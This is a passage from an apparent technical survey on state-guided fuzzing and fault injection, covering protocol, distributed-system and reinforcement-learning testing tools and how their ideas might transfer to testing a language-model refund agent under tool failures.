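*APFuzz* (2026) notes that studies define state inconsistently and that their fuzzers differ as a result. Some recent tools, such as ChatAFL, use a language model to infer the states. A server's state can change without any message from the client. *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine* (2024) gives the example of BGP, a protocol for routing internet traffic, in which a routing update can trigger a transition that a fuzzer can't reach by mutating recorded messages. Stateful fuzzing has also spread beyond its original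 targets. *InterceptFuzz* (2026), for example, applies it to programs that run as a single process.

### Snapshots instead of replay

A fuzzer that keeps a prefix must send it again in every run. AFLNet also has to wait between messages and reset the server after each run, and Meng and colleagues put its average speed at about 20 runs a second. Its users must write a script that removes any files or database entries each run leaves behind.

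*Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) runs the server inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire memory and disk the fuzzer can save and restore. It saves one snapshot just before the server reads its first input. It can save another partway through a sequence of messages, try many variations of the remaining messages, and return to that snapshot after each attempt. If a sequence has 120 messages and the fuzzer tries 50 variations of the last 20, replaying everything takes 50 × 120 = 6,000 messages, while a snapshot after message 100 reduces this to 100 + 50 × 20 = 1,100.

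On LightFTP, AFLNet ran 6 tests a second. Nyx-Net ran 1,557 with only the starting snapshot, and 2,041 when it also took snapshots within sequences. Most of the gain therefore came from fast resets and network simulation, as expected with short test sequences. Inputs are much longer in the game Super Mario Bros. Using only the starting snapshot, Nyx-Net solved its levels on average 4 times faster than an earlier fuzzer, and with later snapshots it was 11 times faster. Nyx-Net also covered more branches than AFLNet on 11 of 13 servers, by about 70% in the best case.

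A perfect reset has a drawback too, because it can prevent some bugs from appearing. Ba and colleagues deliberately let files and unreleased memory build up between connections, and 3 of the 10 history-dependent bugs they found appeared only because of that build-up.

### When the client is under test

None of these experiments involved an agent, so they provide no direct evidence that the methods transfer to agents. The most obvious difference is which side is tested. AFLNet acts as the client to test the server, whereas a fuzzer searching for faults that break an agent acts as the tools to test the agent, which is the client.

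A fuzzer can play the server instead of the client. Schumilo and colleagues also fuzzed the client program of the database MySQL by sending it server messages, and found a memory error within minutes on 52 processor cores. But an agent chooses its own requests, and it may choose differently each time. A fuzzer that plays the tools can only answer those requests, so it can't repeat one the way AFLNet can always send `USER foo` again. If the agent opens the mailbox at the point where it read the orders service in the recorded run, the recorded answer doesn't fit the request. AFLNet also assumes that the same messages always lead to the same states, which is false for an agent even when every tool result is the same.

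Restoring the prefix avoids the mismatch. If an agent's only state is its trajectory, the tester can give the model the recorded trajectory up to a chosen call and let it continue. The state of the tools must match that history. If the trajectory shows that R1 issued the refund, the payment system must contain that refund, and if the next attempt starts before R1, the refund must be gone. A tester can do this by restoring a snapshot of a test system, but can't undo a payment or an email that has reached a real customer.

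Suppose the tester wants 32 runs in which the refund agent's email fails and the agent leaves a ticket comment instead. Each full run takes six model turns, one for each of the calls O, P, R1, E and T and one for the closing message. If the tester records the first four calls once as a prefix and replaces the result of E with an error, each run needs only the last two turns. This cuts the total from 192 turns to 68, although the model still has to read the prefix each time. The 32 runs then measure how well the agent recovers from one history. To estimate its success rate on the whole task, the tester needs prefixes from several separate runs.

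AFLNet's fixed suffix has no direct equivalent in agent testing, because after the fault the agent may make calls that are not in the recorded run. The tools therefore have to respond live, or at least be replaced by a working simulation.

### A state label for the refund agent

The closest match to a server's memory is the agent's whole context, everything the model reads before its next step. The context is useless as a state label, because even two undisturbed runs soon differ in wording, so every run would count as new. StateAFL deals with such differences by setting a tolerance wide enough to make repeated runs agree. This works on servers that testers have patched to remove randomness. But two runs of an agent may differ because the agent took a different route, and a tolerance wide enough to make them agree would hide that difference.

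A tester could instead write a label by hand from facts that matter to the task. For the refund, it might record whether the agent knows the order, whether the refund is untried, pending (tried without success) or issued, and whether the customer has received a notice. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible labels. A run with a fault at R1 passes through five of them:

| Event | Order known | Refund | Customer told |
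|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | untried | no |
| O returns the order | yes | untried | no |
| P returns the policy | yes | untried | no |
| R1 returns an error | yes | pending | no |
| R2 issues the refund | yes | issued | no |
| E sends the notice | yes | issued | yes |

An undisturbed run never has a pending refund, so a fuzzer would keep this run and could use its first three calls as a prefix for testing R2. The label works well here because a fault at R1 is one of the two faults in the harmful combination of R1 and R2.

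It works less well for the other fallbacks. If O fails and the agent finds the order in the mailbox, the run passes through the same labels as an undisturbed run. The fuzzer would discard it, although the agent has already lost one of its two sources for the order. The same happens when the email fails and the agent comments on the ticket instead. Counting a step that leaves the label unchanged as a transition would reveal the failure at O, but an agent that reads the policy first produces the same transition without any fault. Tracking the sequence of tools called would separate these cases, but the fuzzer would then treat many harmless reorderings as new.

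The label also doesn't show whether the agent has read the policy or whether the order details are correct, since a stale record counts as a known order. The most serious omission is whether the money for the pending refund moved before the error. The tester can add this by recording both what the payment system contains and what the agent has read about it. But each added fact multiplies the number of labels, and ten yes-or-no facts already give 1,024. At several dollars a run, most of those labels would never get enough runs to show whether the agent handles them reliably.

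## Fault schedules as test inputs for distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, or nodes, that cooperate by exchanging messages. Nodes can crash and restart, messages can arrive late, and a network partition can stop some nodes from reaching others. Testers inject these faults using a test input called a fault schedule, which specifies which faults occur and when. Fuzzers that search for harmful schedules are the closest software precedent for injecting faults around an agent, because they disturb a system's surroundings while it does its ordinary work.

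### Jepsen's random faults

Jepsen, the database tester, needs a small set of scripts that start the system, send it client requests and inject faults. While the clients read and write, a separate process called the nemesis crashes nodes or cuts the network. Afterwards a checker searches the history, the full list of requests and responses, for anything a correct database could not have produced, such as a read that returns an old value after another client has seen the new one. The checker needs only rules that every correct history obeys, not the right answer to each request. "Exactly one refund" is a rule of the same kind.

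Jepsen picks its faults at random unless the tester writes a schedule by hand. Meng, Pîrlea and colleagues (2023), in *Greybox Fuzzing of Distributed Systems*, point out that random schedules often repeat each other in effect, for example by crashing one node after another. They illustrate what such schedules miss with a bug in Dqlite, a distributed version of the database SQLite:

1. In a cluster of five servers, server 4 asks the leader, server 1, to remove it from the cluster.
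2. A partition separates servers 1 and 2 from the rest, so only server 2 receives the membership change.
3. Server 2 saves a snapshot and discards older log entries, including the last membership list that a majority had accepted.
4. Server 1 crashes, the network recovers, and server 3 becomes leader.
5. Server 2 now has to undo the membership change. It looks for the old list, can't find it, and fails.

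The schedule contains only a removal, a partition and a crash, but they have to come at the right moments. If the partition had started after three servers received the change, a majority would have had it and there would have been nothing to undo. Jepsen did not find this bug in 24 hours.

### How Mallory chooses the next fault

Meng, Pîrlea and colleagues built a fuzzer called Mallory on top of Jepsen, using the same kinds of fault. Mallory took 8.7 hours on average to find the Dqlite bug. It chooses each fault in five steps while the system is running.

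1. It records events: network packets, client requests and responses, and the moments when a node reaches a marked place in its code. The researchers marked 103 to 157 places per system, which took about 20 minutes each time. They had first tried edge coverage, but it soon stopped rising, because these servers run almost the same code for every request.
2. It arranges the events in a timeline. One event happens before another if it comes earlier on the same node, or if a chain of messages leads from the first to the second. Mallory needs the messages because the clocks of different nodes disagree.
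3. It summarises the timeline. No two runs produce the same timeline, so Mallory keeps only which types of event happened before which others at each node, such as "commit before rollback".
4. It compares the summary with earlier ones, using a hash that gives similar sets similar values. A summary counts as a new state if it differs enough from all known states. The researchers set the threshold from runs without faults, so that 90% of those runs' summaries count as the same state, the convention that StateAFL also follows.
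5. It updates a table of scores, one for each pair of a state and a fault, and uses the scores to choose the next fault.

The last step is Q-learning, a standard method for learning which action to take in which situation. After fault *a* has taken the system from state *s* to state *s′*, Mallory sets

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right),$$

where the reward *r* is 0 if *s′* is new and −1 if it is not, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.6. It then picks each fault with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. All scores start at 0. If a fault leads to a known state whose best score is 0, its own score drops to −0.1, and with repetition it approaches −1. Between that fault and one other still at 0, the chance of picking it falls from 50% to 27%. It never reaches zero, which is sensible because the same fault may have a different effect at another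 moment.

Meng, Pîrlea and colleagues ran Mallory and Jepsen on six widely used systems (Braft, Dqlite, MongoDB, Redis, ScyllaDB and TiKV), ten times for 24 hours each. Mallory reached 54% more distinct states than Jepsen on average, with gains between 36% and 76%, and matched Jepsen's coverage in less than half the time. However, the comparison counts states as Mallory defines them, and Mallory is rewarded for finding them, so the bug counts are more independent evidence.

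| | Jepsen | Mallory |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs reproduced, out of 16 | 9 | 14 |
| New bugs found, out of 22 | 4 | 22 |

The comparison on new bugs favors Mallory because it includes only bugs that Mallory found, in systems whose developers had already tested them with Jepsen. The known bugs give a fairer comparison because they came from the projects' public issue lists. Mallory and Jepsen found the easy ones equally fast. The two that neither found appear to need faults such as disk errors, which the experiment did not include, and no rule for choosing faults can find a bug that needs a fault the tool cannot inject. The experiments also do not separate the effect of the timeline summaries from that of the learned choice of faults.

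### States of a formal model

A fuzzer guided by happens-before pairs still counts many harmless reorderings as new. *Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (Gulcan, Ozkan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a master process can handle a request only after two helper processes have registered with it. The messages can arrive in ten different orders. Merging orders that differ only in unrelated messages leaves eight, and a fuzzer guided by order would count all eight as new. In four of the eight, the request arrives too early and nothing happens. Two well-chosen runs are enough to reach every state that matters.

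ModelFuzz, a fuzzer for distributed systems, takes its states from a formal model of the system written in TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. Engineers often write such models when they design a protocol. ModelFuzz runs a schedule of message deliveries, crashes and restarts, and translates each event into a step of the model. If the model enters a new state, ModelFuzz keeps the schedule. It mutates schedules by swapping two deliveries or moving a crash. Because a particular message might never be sent in the new run, each delivery is specified as "the next message from this node to that one", which keeps the mutated schedule usable when the system reacts differently.

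Even in a formal model, states can count as new without differing in a way that matters. In Raft, a protocol that lets nodes agree on a leader and a common log, every election attempt raises a counter called the term number, so a cluster that keeps failing to elect a leader enters a "new" state each time. Gulcan and colleagues had to treat states that differed only in this number as the same. When they ran Mallory for comparison on RedisRaft, a Raft module for the database Redis, Mallory's state count rose linearly because of the term numbers. When term numbers were ignored, Mallory and their own tool covered about the same number of states, and each found bugs that the other missed.

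They also compared several kinds of guidance on RedisRaft, in 21 runs of 12 hours each:

| Guidance | Model states reached (random = 1) | Bugs found, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 1.00 | 8 |
| Lines of code | 1.06 | 8 |
| Order of messages | 0.91 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.43 | 6 |
| States of the formal model | 2.58 | 12 |

The learning tool reached nearly as many states as ModelFuzz but found half as many bugs, so state coverage can't stand in for bugs found here, just as branch coverage couldn't for ordinary programs. ModelFuzz alone found three of the bugs, but each turned up in only one of its 21 runs, so its lead is less secure than it looks.

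On etcd-raft, another Raft implementation, ModelFuzz covered no more states than random testing, because consulting the model took time that the other methods used for more runs. On RedisRaft, restarting the nodes was so slow that the time spent consulting the model hardly mattered. It would matter even less for an agent, whose runs cost dollars.

### Recovery code and inferred states

Many systems have no formal model, but code coverage can substitute for one. *Coverage Guided Fault Injection for Cloud Systems* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a sign that a system has started to recover in a new way. The paper's fuzzer, CrashFuzz, crashes and reboots nodes only at input and output operations. A crash wipes a node's memory but not what it has already written to disk or sent to other nodes, so all crashes between two consecutive operations leave the same state behind.

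This still leaves a huge number of schedules. In a five-node run of the file system HDFS, with about 400 such operations per node, there are 2,000 ways to inject one crash, about 1.6 million ways to crash two different nodes and about 640 million ways to crash three. CrashFuzz builds longer schedules by adding one fault at a time to a schedule it has already run. If a run covers no new code, CrashFuzz drops the schedule when the newest fault was a reboot but keeps extending it when the newest fault was a crash. It found four previously unknown bugs and one known bug in ZooKeeper, HDFS and HBase. *FaultFuzz* (Feng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) reports five bugs in the same three systems, found with a successor that uses similar feedback.

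Some bugs appear only under a fault much subtler than a crash. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems with Inferred Abstract States* (Wu, Pan and Huang, 2024) describes an incident in ZooKeeper, a service that other systems use for coordination. A network problem stalled a single write while the leader was sending a snapshot to a new follower, and the same delay at another moment would have been harmless. The stalled write held a lock, so clients could no longer create entries, although reads still worked and the leader still answered pings.

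Their tool, Legolas, injects errors and delays at individual operations inside the program. It groups these operations by abstract states that it infers from the code. If a long-running task checks a stored variable and then takes a distinct action, such as starting a snapshot, Legolas treats that branch as a separate state. A counter that rises from 1 to 2 without changing what the task does creates no new state, which avoids the false novelty that term numbers caused in Raft.

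Legolas doesn't simply inject a fault whenever it sees a new state. It concentrates on one state per run, rotates through the states, and gives each a budget of five injections before starting again. Within the chosen state it decides at random whether to fault each operation, with probability

$$p=1-0.01^{1/(c+1)},$$

where *c* is the number of operations seen in that state so far. For *c* = 10, *p* is 34%, so the fault can land on a later operation, but the chance that all ten pass untouched is only about 1.5%.

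Wu and colleagues tested Legolas on six large systems, with 2,000 runs per experiment and at most one fault per run. It found 20 new bugs. When it used the same inferred states but injected a fault only when the system entered a new state, it found 8, and random injection found 3. Knowing the state therefore helped, but finding most of the bugs also took several attempts within the same state, because a fault often did no harm at the first opportunity.

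### A planner for AI infrastructure

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) applies coverage guidance to the hardware and management software of large computing clusters that train AI models, not to agents. Its planner uses a graph in which an edge means that a fault in one component can spread to another, for example from a graphics processor to the firmware that monitors it. Coverage is the share of edges that the tests have exercised. The planner scores each possible test by how common the fault has been (weight 0.4), how many components it could reach (0.3) and how much of its path is still uncovered (0.3), then runs the highest-scoring test and recalculates the scores.

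The evaluation was mostly a simulation on graphs of three platforms. For the oldest platform, the researchers inferred edges from components that appeared together in 72,550 repair tickets, though some of these pairings may be coincidental rather than the result of spreading faults. For the two newer platforms, they used design documents and test plans. The planner covered all edges in 9 to 12 tests, while the existing plans, with 233 to 459 test cases each, covered 20 to 25%.

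However, most of that gain came from using tests that cross several layers, and little came from how the planner chose among them. On the two newer platforms, picking such tests at random took a median of 14 and 11, compared with 12 and 9 for the planner. Full coverage of a graph also gives no information about paths missing from it.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran four of the planned tests on real hardware. All four confirmed the predicted paths, and they revealed problems the graph had not predicted. One fault made some sensors disappear instead of reporting bad values, and the health checker raised no alarm because it examined only sensors that still responded. The planner doesn't yet account for how fast a fault spreads, so its coverage measure can't distinguish an early fault from a late one.

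### Timing in the refund task

That distinction matters for the refund agent. Suppose the connection breaks during R1, the agent retries after a timeout, and the payment system doesn't recognise repeated requests.

| When the connection breaks | What the agent reads | Refunds recorded at that moment | Refunds after one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request arrives | Timeout | 0 | 1 |
| After the request arrives but before the system records the refund | Timeout | 0, but one is on its way | 2 |
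| After the system records the refund | Timeout | 1 | 2 |

All three runs have the same fault at the same fault point, and the agent's trajectory is identical up to the retry, so including R1 in a fault set isn't enough to distinguish them. Checking the payment records before retrying would save the agent in the third case but perhaps not in the second, where the refund may appear just after the check.

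In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends aiming faults at the gap between an outside effect and the record of it. Her protocol interrupts the work at five points, from before it starts to after its completion is recorded, and checks whether a retry with the same identifier avoids repeating the effect.

A novelty signal for such tests has to include tool events as well as the trajectory. If both the payment system and the fault injector keep logs, the pair "refund recorded before response dropped" appears only in the third case. A summary like Mallory's would then count the pair as new behaviour, even if no one had named duplicate refunds as a target.

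The same summary would also differ between a run that reads the order first and one that reads the policy first. This difference is harmless for the tools, and a task model in the style of ModelFuzz could merge the two runs once the agent has read both documents. But the sequence of results in the trajectory can influence what a language model writes next, so a tester would need repeated runs from each history to show that the agent behaves the same way in both.

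Three of the seven fault points (O, M and P) only read data. If each of the other four can fail either before or after its effect, timing increases the number of fault sets from 128 to 2³ × 3⁴ = 648. That count omits the second row of the table, where the effect arrives late.

Clock times are a poor way to specify such faults, because a model may take two seconds or twenty to produce a call. Call numbers are little better when the agent can change its sequence of calls. A tester could instead adapt ModelFuzz's indirect references and specify "drop the response to the next refund request after the system has recorded the refund", which applies whatever calls the agent made earlier.

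Mallory's learned choice of faults is harder to transfer to agents. Each of its schedules has 12 steps of 2.5 seconds and a 5-second reset, so a 24-hour campaign fits about 2,470 schedules. At 5 to 15 dollars a run, that many agent runs would cost roughly 12,000 to 37,000 dollars. Mallory also did no better than Jepsen at the start of its campaigns, before it had learned which faults led to new states, so a tester who can afford only a few hundred runs might see little benefit from the learning. Legolas's fixed rotation through states needs no learning period, but Legolas also ran thousands of tests on each system.

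## State novelty in the testing of learned policies

Unlike the programs in the previous sections, whose code people wrote, a reinforcement-learning policy is a learned rule that maps states to actions. A driving policy, for example, takes in the positions and speeds of nearby cars and outputs steering and braking. During training, a program tries actions, receives rewards (numbers that score the results) and adjusts the rule to increase them. The rule is usually a neural network, which does much the same arithmetic for every state, so branch coverage is of little use in testing it.

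People who test learned policies therefore look for novelty in the states a run passes through. Their work is a closer precedent for testing language-model agents than server fuzzing is, because in both cases a learned model makes the decisions and the tester controls only the model's environment.

### How MDPFuzz chooses a starting state

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) uses the starting state as the test input. In the driving simulator CARLA, that state is the positions and angles of 100 vehicles. MDPFuzz never changes a state in the middle of a run, because that could produce a sequence that can't happen on a real road. It counts only crashes, not odd decisions. In one experiment, forcing one extreme steering decision per 100-frame run caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and forcing half of the decisions caused a collision in only 11.5% of runs.

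The fuzzer works as follows:

1. It samples random starting states for two hours, runs the policy from each, and fits a density model to the resulting sequences of states.
2. It estimates each seed's sensitivity by shifting the starting state slightly and running the policy again. Sensitivity is the change in total reward divided by the size of the shift.
3. It picks a seed with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, adds small random noise to it, and checks that the new starting state is valid.
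4. It runs an episode, which is one run of the policy from that starting state. If the policy crashes, it saves the starting state as a failure.
5. Otherwise, it keeps the new starting state as a seed if the run earned less reward than its parent's or had a density below a threshold. After a low-density run it also updates the density model, so that similar runs stop counting as new.

Low reward suggests that the policy came close to failing, low density suggests that the run was unusual, and high sensitivity suggests that further small changes will have large effects.

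### The density of a run

For a run through *n* states *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, MDPFuzz computes

$$d=p(s_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n}\frac{q(s_{i-1},s_i)}{p(s_{i-1})}.$$

The density of a run is how common its starting state is, multiplied by how common each move is given the state before it. This calculation relies on the Markov property, that the next state depends only on the current one. MDPFuzz estimates *p*, the density of single states, and *q*, the density of pairs of successive states, with two Gaussian mixture models, each a sum of several bell curves. Scoring a run this way took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many runs came before, while comparing it directly with 3,000 earlier runs took 157 seconds.

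Suppose a walking robot's state is just its lean and its speed, scaled so that both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in past runs. One bell curve describes the states, so *p*(*x*, *y*) = e^(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2)/2π. In past runs, the next state usually lay near 0.8 times the current one, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction. Two short runs then score as follows:

| Run | First state | Second state | Density of first state | Density of the move | Product |
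|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.097 | 0.442 | 0.043 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.097 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Under the threshold of 0.01 that Pang and colleagues used, run A counts as familiar and run B as new. Each state in run B is common on its own, but a robot rarely reverses its speed in a single step.

The product is an unreliable measure of novelty in longer runs. If run A continued for 100 states and every move were the most typical one possible, its density would be about 10⁻³⁶ and it would count as new. If the tester measured lean and speed in units twice as large, the same run would have a density of about 10²⁴ and count as familiar. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, did observe that most values were either near zero or near infinity, and that raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference.

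In the original experiments, MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 crashes in 12 hours on each of five policies. Pang and colleagues also ran it without the density model and found fewer crashes. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the version without the model ran out of useful seeds after about four hours, while the full version went on to find 37 more crashes.

### Curiosity instead of density

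CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaces the density model with two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states that the fuzzer has seen. The novelty of a state *s* is the squared difference between their outputs, *T*(*s*) and *P*(*s*):

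$$E(s)=\lVert T(s)-P(s)\rVert^2.$$

If the fixed network outputs 0.7 for a new kind of state and the predictor outputs 0.1, the squared error is 0.36. After training on similar states, the predictor might output 0.6, and the error drops to 0.01. The fixed network's output is only an arbitrary target for the predictor to learn, so that a large error marks states unlike those the predictor has trained on.

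CureFuzz averages this error over all states in a run. It gives a seed more energy if its run had a high average error or a low reward, or if a small shift in the starting state led to a very different final state. Computing curiosity also takes little time. On a two-legged walking task, CureFuzz needed 0.011 seconds of analysis per test, compared with 0.97 seconds for MDPFuzz.

He and colleagues compared the average number of crashes in five 12-hour campaigns:

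| Task | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, policy trained by reinforcement learning | 120 | 295 | 46 |
| Driving, policy trained to imitate an expert | 86 | 181 | 53 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 | 268 | 46 |
| Cooperative navigation | 52 | 85 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | 126 | 658 | 367 |

Removing curiosity lowered CureFuzz's crash count on every task, which is good evidence that curiosity helps. The comparison with MDPFuzz is harder to interpret. On the walking task, CureFuzz found almost three times as many crashes as MDPFuzz even without curiosity, so much of its lead there must come from something else. He and colleagues also used the original MDPFuzz code, which turned out to have serious bugs, and did not include random testing in the comparison.

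### The same fuzzer without density

Mazouni and Gotlieb's replicability study began with that code. In the cooperative navigation task, the fuzzer stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed during the run, so the fuzzer mutated final states instead. In the walking task, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. Only the walking task had a version without density, and that version still computed the densities and then ignored them, which wasted much of its running time.

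They repaired the code, wrote the missing versions and repeated the experiment with equal time for both fuzzers. The version without density guidance found more crashes on three of the four tasks, and the version with it found more on driving. Density guidance also seemed to help in cooperative navigation until they fixed all the bugs, which suggests that the bugs had affected the original result.

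This comparison leaves open whether density is a poor guide or merely slow to compute. To find out, Mazouni and Gotlieb reimplemented both fuzzers and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks, regardless of running time. The version without density was never worse, and it found 175% more failures on aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more on driving, including the task where density had won before. They also tried 20 combinations of the density model's other two settings, and none justified using the model.

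The equal-test comparison matters most for language-model agents. Computing densities more than doubled the running time on every task except driving, where the simulator itself is slow. The computation would add little to the time an agent's run takes, but the 5,000-test results give no reason to expect that using density would improve the choice of tests.

The winning fuzzer still used reward and sensitivity to guide its search. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, a lunar landing task where the policy failed from about 0.5% of starting states, all three methods did equally well.

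### Many crashes of few kinds

Random testing has done better in some later comparisons. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran five methods and random testing for 12 hours each, five times per task. They also grouped the crashes by how the policy moved beforehand, to roughly count the different kinds of failure. The table compares four of the methods with random testing. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if its states resemble earlier ones, and QDFuzz searches for failures that differ in behaviour.

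| Method | Crashes, Mountain Car | Crashes, walking | Crashes, driving | Kinds of crash, walking | Kinds of crash, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks, but this doesn't show that density guidance helps. Kang and colleagues used an updated version because of the replicability study, and they don't specify whether it still computes densities. It ran 81% as many tests as random testing on the walking task, which suggests that it no longer computes them.

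CureFuzz found fewer crashes than random testing on every task, although the gap on the driving task is well within the variation between runs. The cause may be the way it discards seeds more than its use of curiosity. On the walking task, it started with 1,000 seeds, found exactly 1,000 crashes in every campaign and stopped early.

Novel inputs also did not guarantee novel failures. On the walking task, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from eight groups of starting states but showed only two kinds of behaviour. Every other method's crashes came from two groups, yet random testing's showed almost 16 kinds of behaviour. On driving, MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing but only a third as many kinds of behaviour.

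A crash count can also include crashes from starting states where no policy could succeed. Pang and colleagues tried to exclude these states when generating tests, for example by starting the car at rest. Kang and colleagues instead counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same starting state. Without such a check, a fuzzer that favours unusual states can appear effective by finding impossible ones.

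Two other studies search for variety as well as failure. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extended a search for likely failures to also seek different scenarios. Their tool found up to 83% more unique failures in a driving task and up to 40% more in a parking task than the search for failures alone. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to predict which tests will fail before running them in the simulator. With 50 simulator runs per search, it generally found more kinds of failure than the other methods. But on a road-driving task, an evolutionary search using its predictions kept producing the same crash. The study's explanation is that an accurate predictor kept the search in one dense region of failures, while noisier predictors let it move away and find others.

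### How guidance can mislead

Total crash counts favour methods that exploit a failure once they have found it. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead counted the tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 searches. The policies they tested were well trained, with 56 to 226 failures in 100,000 random tests. Their method, PRT, spreads tests evenly over the possible starting states, without using what happened in earlier runs, but begins with the states a person would expect to be hard, such as those with a high initial speed.

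| Task | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 616 | 614 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 525 |

The rewards explain much of the difference. In Cart Pole, where the policy has to balance a pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward can't show which ones came close to failure. In Mountain Car, low-reward successes surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found a failure in under 100 tests. In Lunar Lander, some safe starting states also earn low rewards and draw the search away from the failures.

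Lin and colleagues had to turn off the density model for Humanoid, a simulated walking body, because scoring one test took about 553 seconds. Some of the smaller differences on that task may be due to chance because the number of tests varied greatly between searches.

### When the state is text

Density guidance requires each state to be a list of numbers and the process to have the Markov property. Text from an agent's run doesn't readily provide both. If the state is only the latest tool result, the Markov property fails. After a timeout, for example, the refund agent's next call may depend on whether an earlier result showed the refund had gone through. If the state is the whole trajectory, it includes that history, but two runs almost never have the same trajectory, so a density model has no similar past states to learn from. A language model could assign the text a probability, but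 a low value might only mean that the customer has an unusual name.

Curiosity-based testing doesn't require a density estimate or the Markov property, but its networks still take only numbers as input. If a tester encodes text so that differences in wording are preserved, a rephrased error message can produce as large a prediction error as a duplicate payment.

The other two signals don't carry over easily either. A pass-or-fail outcome check gives every successful refund the same score. The same was true of successes in Cart Pole, where both fuzzers needed more than four times as many tests as random testing. A graded score could help, such as one that also counts the failed calls the agent made before succeeding. Measuring sensitivity requires a small change to the starting state, such as moving a car by a few centimetres, and faults have no natural equivalent. The tester could compare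 a run with an added fault to a run without it, but two runs would be too few, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time both with and without the fault will give different outcomes in 18% of such pairs.

Mazouni and Gotlieb avoided most of this problem by fixing the random choices in their simulators, so that a starting state always led to the same run. An agent's tester usually can't do that, which makes a fair comparison with unguided search expensive. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran 5,000 tests with each of three methods and repeated the experiment five times. Doing the same on a single agent task would take 75,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run, that would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million.

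## Coverage of a language-model agent's behaviour

The harness, the program around an agent's model, runs largely the same code whatever the model decides. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that can read or change a file. Both actions take the same branches, although only changing the file affects the user's work. Branch coverage may likewise fail to distinguish the refund agent's email to the customer from its comment on the support ticket.

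Branch coverage can also reach 100% while failures remain. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, ran four fuzzers on Workflow Designer, a small program in which several agents share a task. All four covered 100% of its statements and branches, but one, which also checked what the agents had done, reported five failures that were not crashes.

### Harness branches that depend on the model

Some harness code does depend on the model's output, such as the code that checks a tool call's arguments or decides what to do after a tool error. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this code there is, counting statements that depend directly or indirectly on the output of a model call. In ten widely used open-source agents, it made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches on average. The developers' own tests ran 44% of those lines and 41% of those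 branches.

Existing tests leave large gaps in the code that injected faults would reach. Xiong and colleagues classified 700 of the conditions by hand. The tests exercised every outcome of 63 of the 165 conditions that handle tool calls, but only 16 of the 87 that process feedback such as tool results, and 9 of the 51 that handle error recovery.

Coverage guidance works well on this code because a tester can replace the model with scripted replies, which makes the tests fast and repeatable, as in ordinary fuzzing. HarnessTester, a tool by Xiong and colleagues, finds uncovered code of this kind and has a language model write tests for it. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. It also detected 43 of 250 historical bugs, while the best general-purpose test generator detected 2. Part of that lead comes from the help HarnessTester gives the model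 in building valid test set-ups, rather than from coverage.

But a scripted model can't show what the real one would do. If R1 times out, harness coverage can confirm that the program passed the timeout on to the model, but not whether the real model would then retry, give up or tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### Tools, transitions and sequences

A measure of the model's choices has to come from the trajectory. The simplest measures use the names of the tools in a run, *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₘ:

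- Tool coverage records which tools appear.
- Transition coverage records each pair of successive calls, (*t*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ₊₁).
- Sequence coverage treats the whole ordered list as one item.

A run is new if it contains an item that no earlier run contained. The refund agent has six tools, because R1 and R2 are two calls to the same refund tool, R. Suppose the agent always reads the order before the policy and uses each fallback when it needs to. The table compares each run with all the runs above it.

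| Fault | Calls | New tools | New transitions | New sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | O, P, R, E | O, P, R, E | O→P, P→R, R→E | yes |
| Orders service fails | O, M, P, R, E | M | O→M, M→P | yes |
| First refund call fails | O, P, R, R, E | none | R→R | yes |
| Email fails | O, P, R, E, T | T | E→T | yes |
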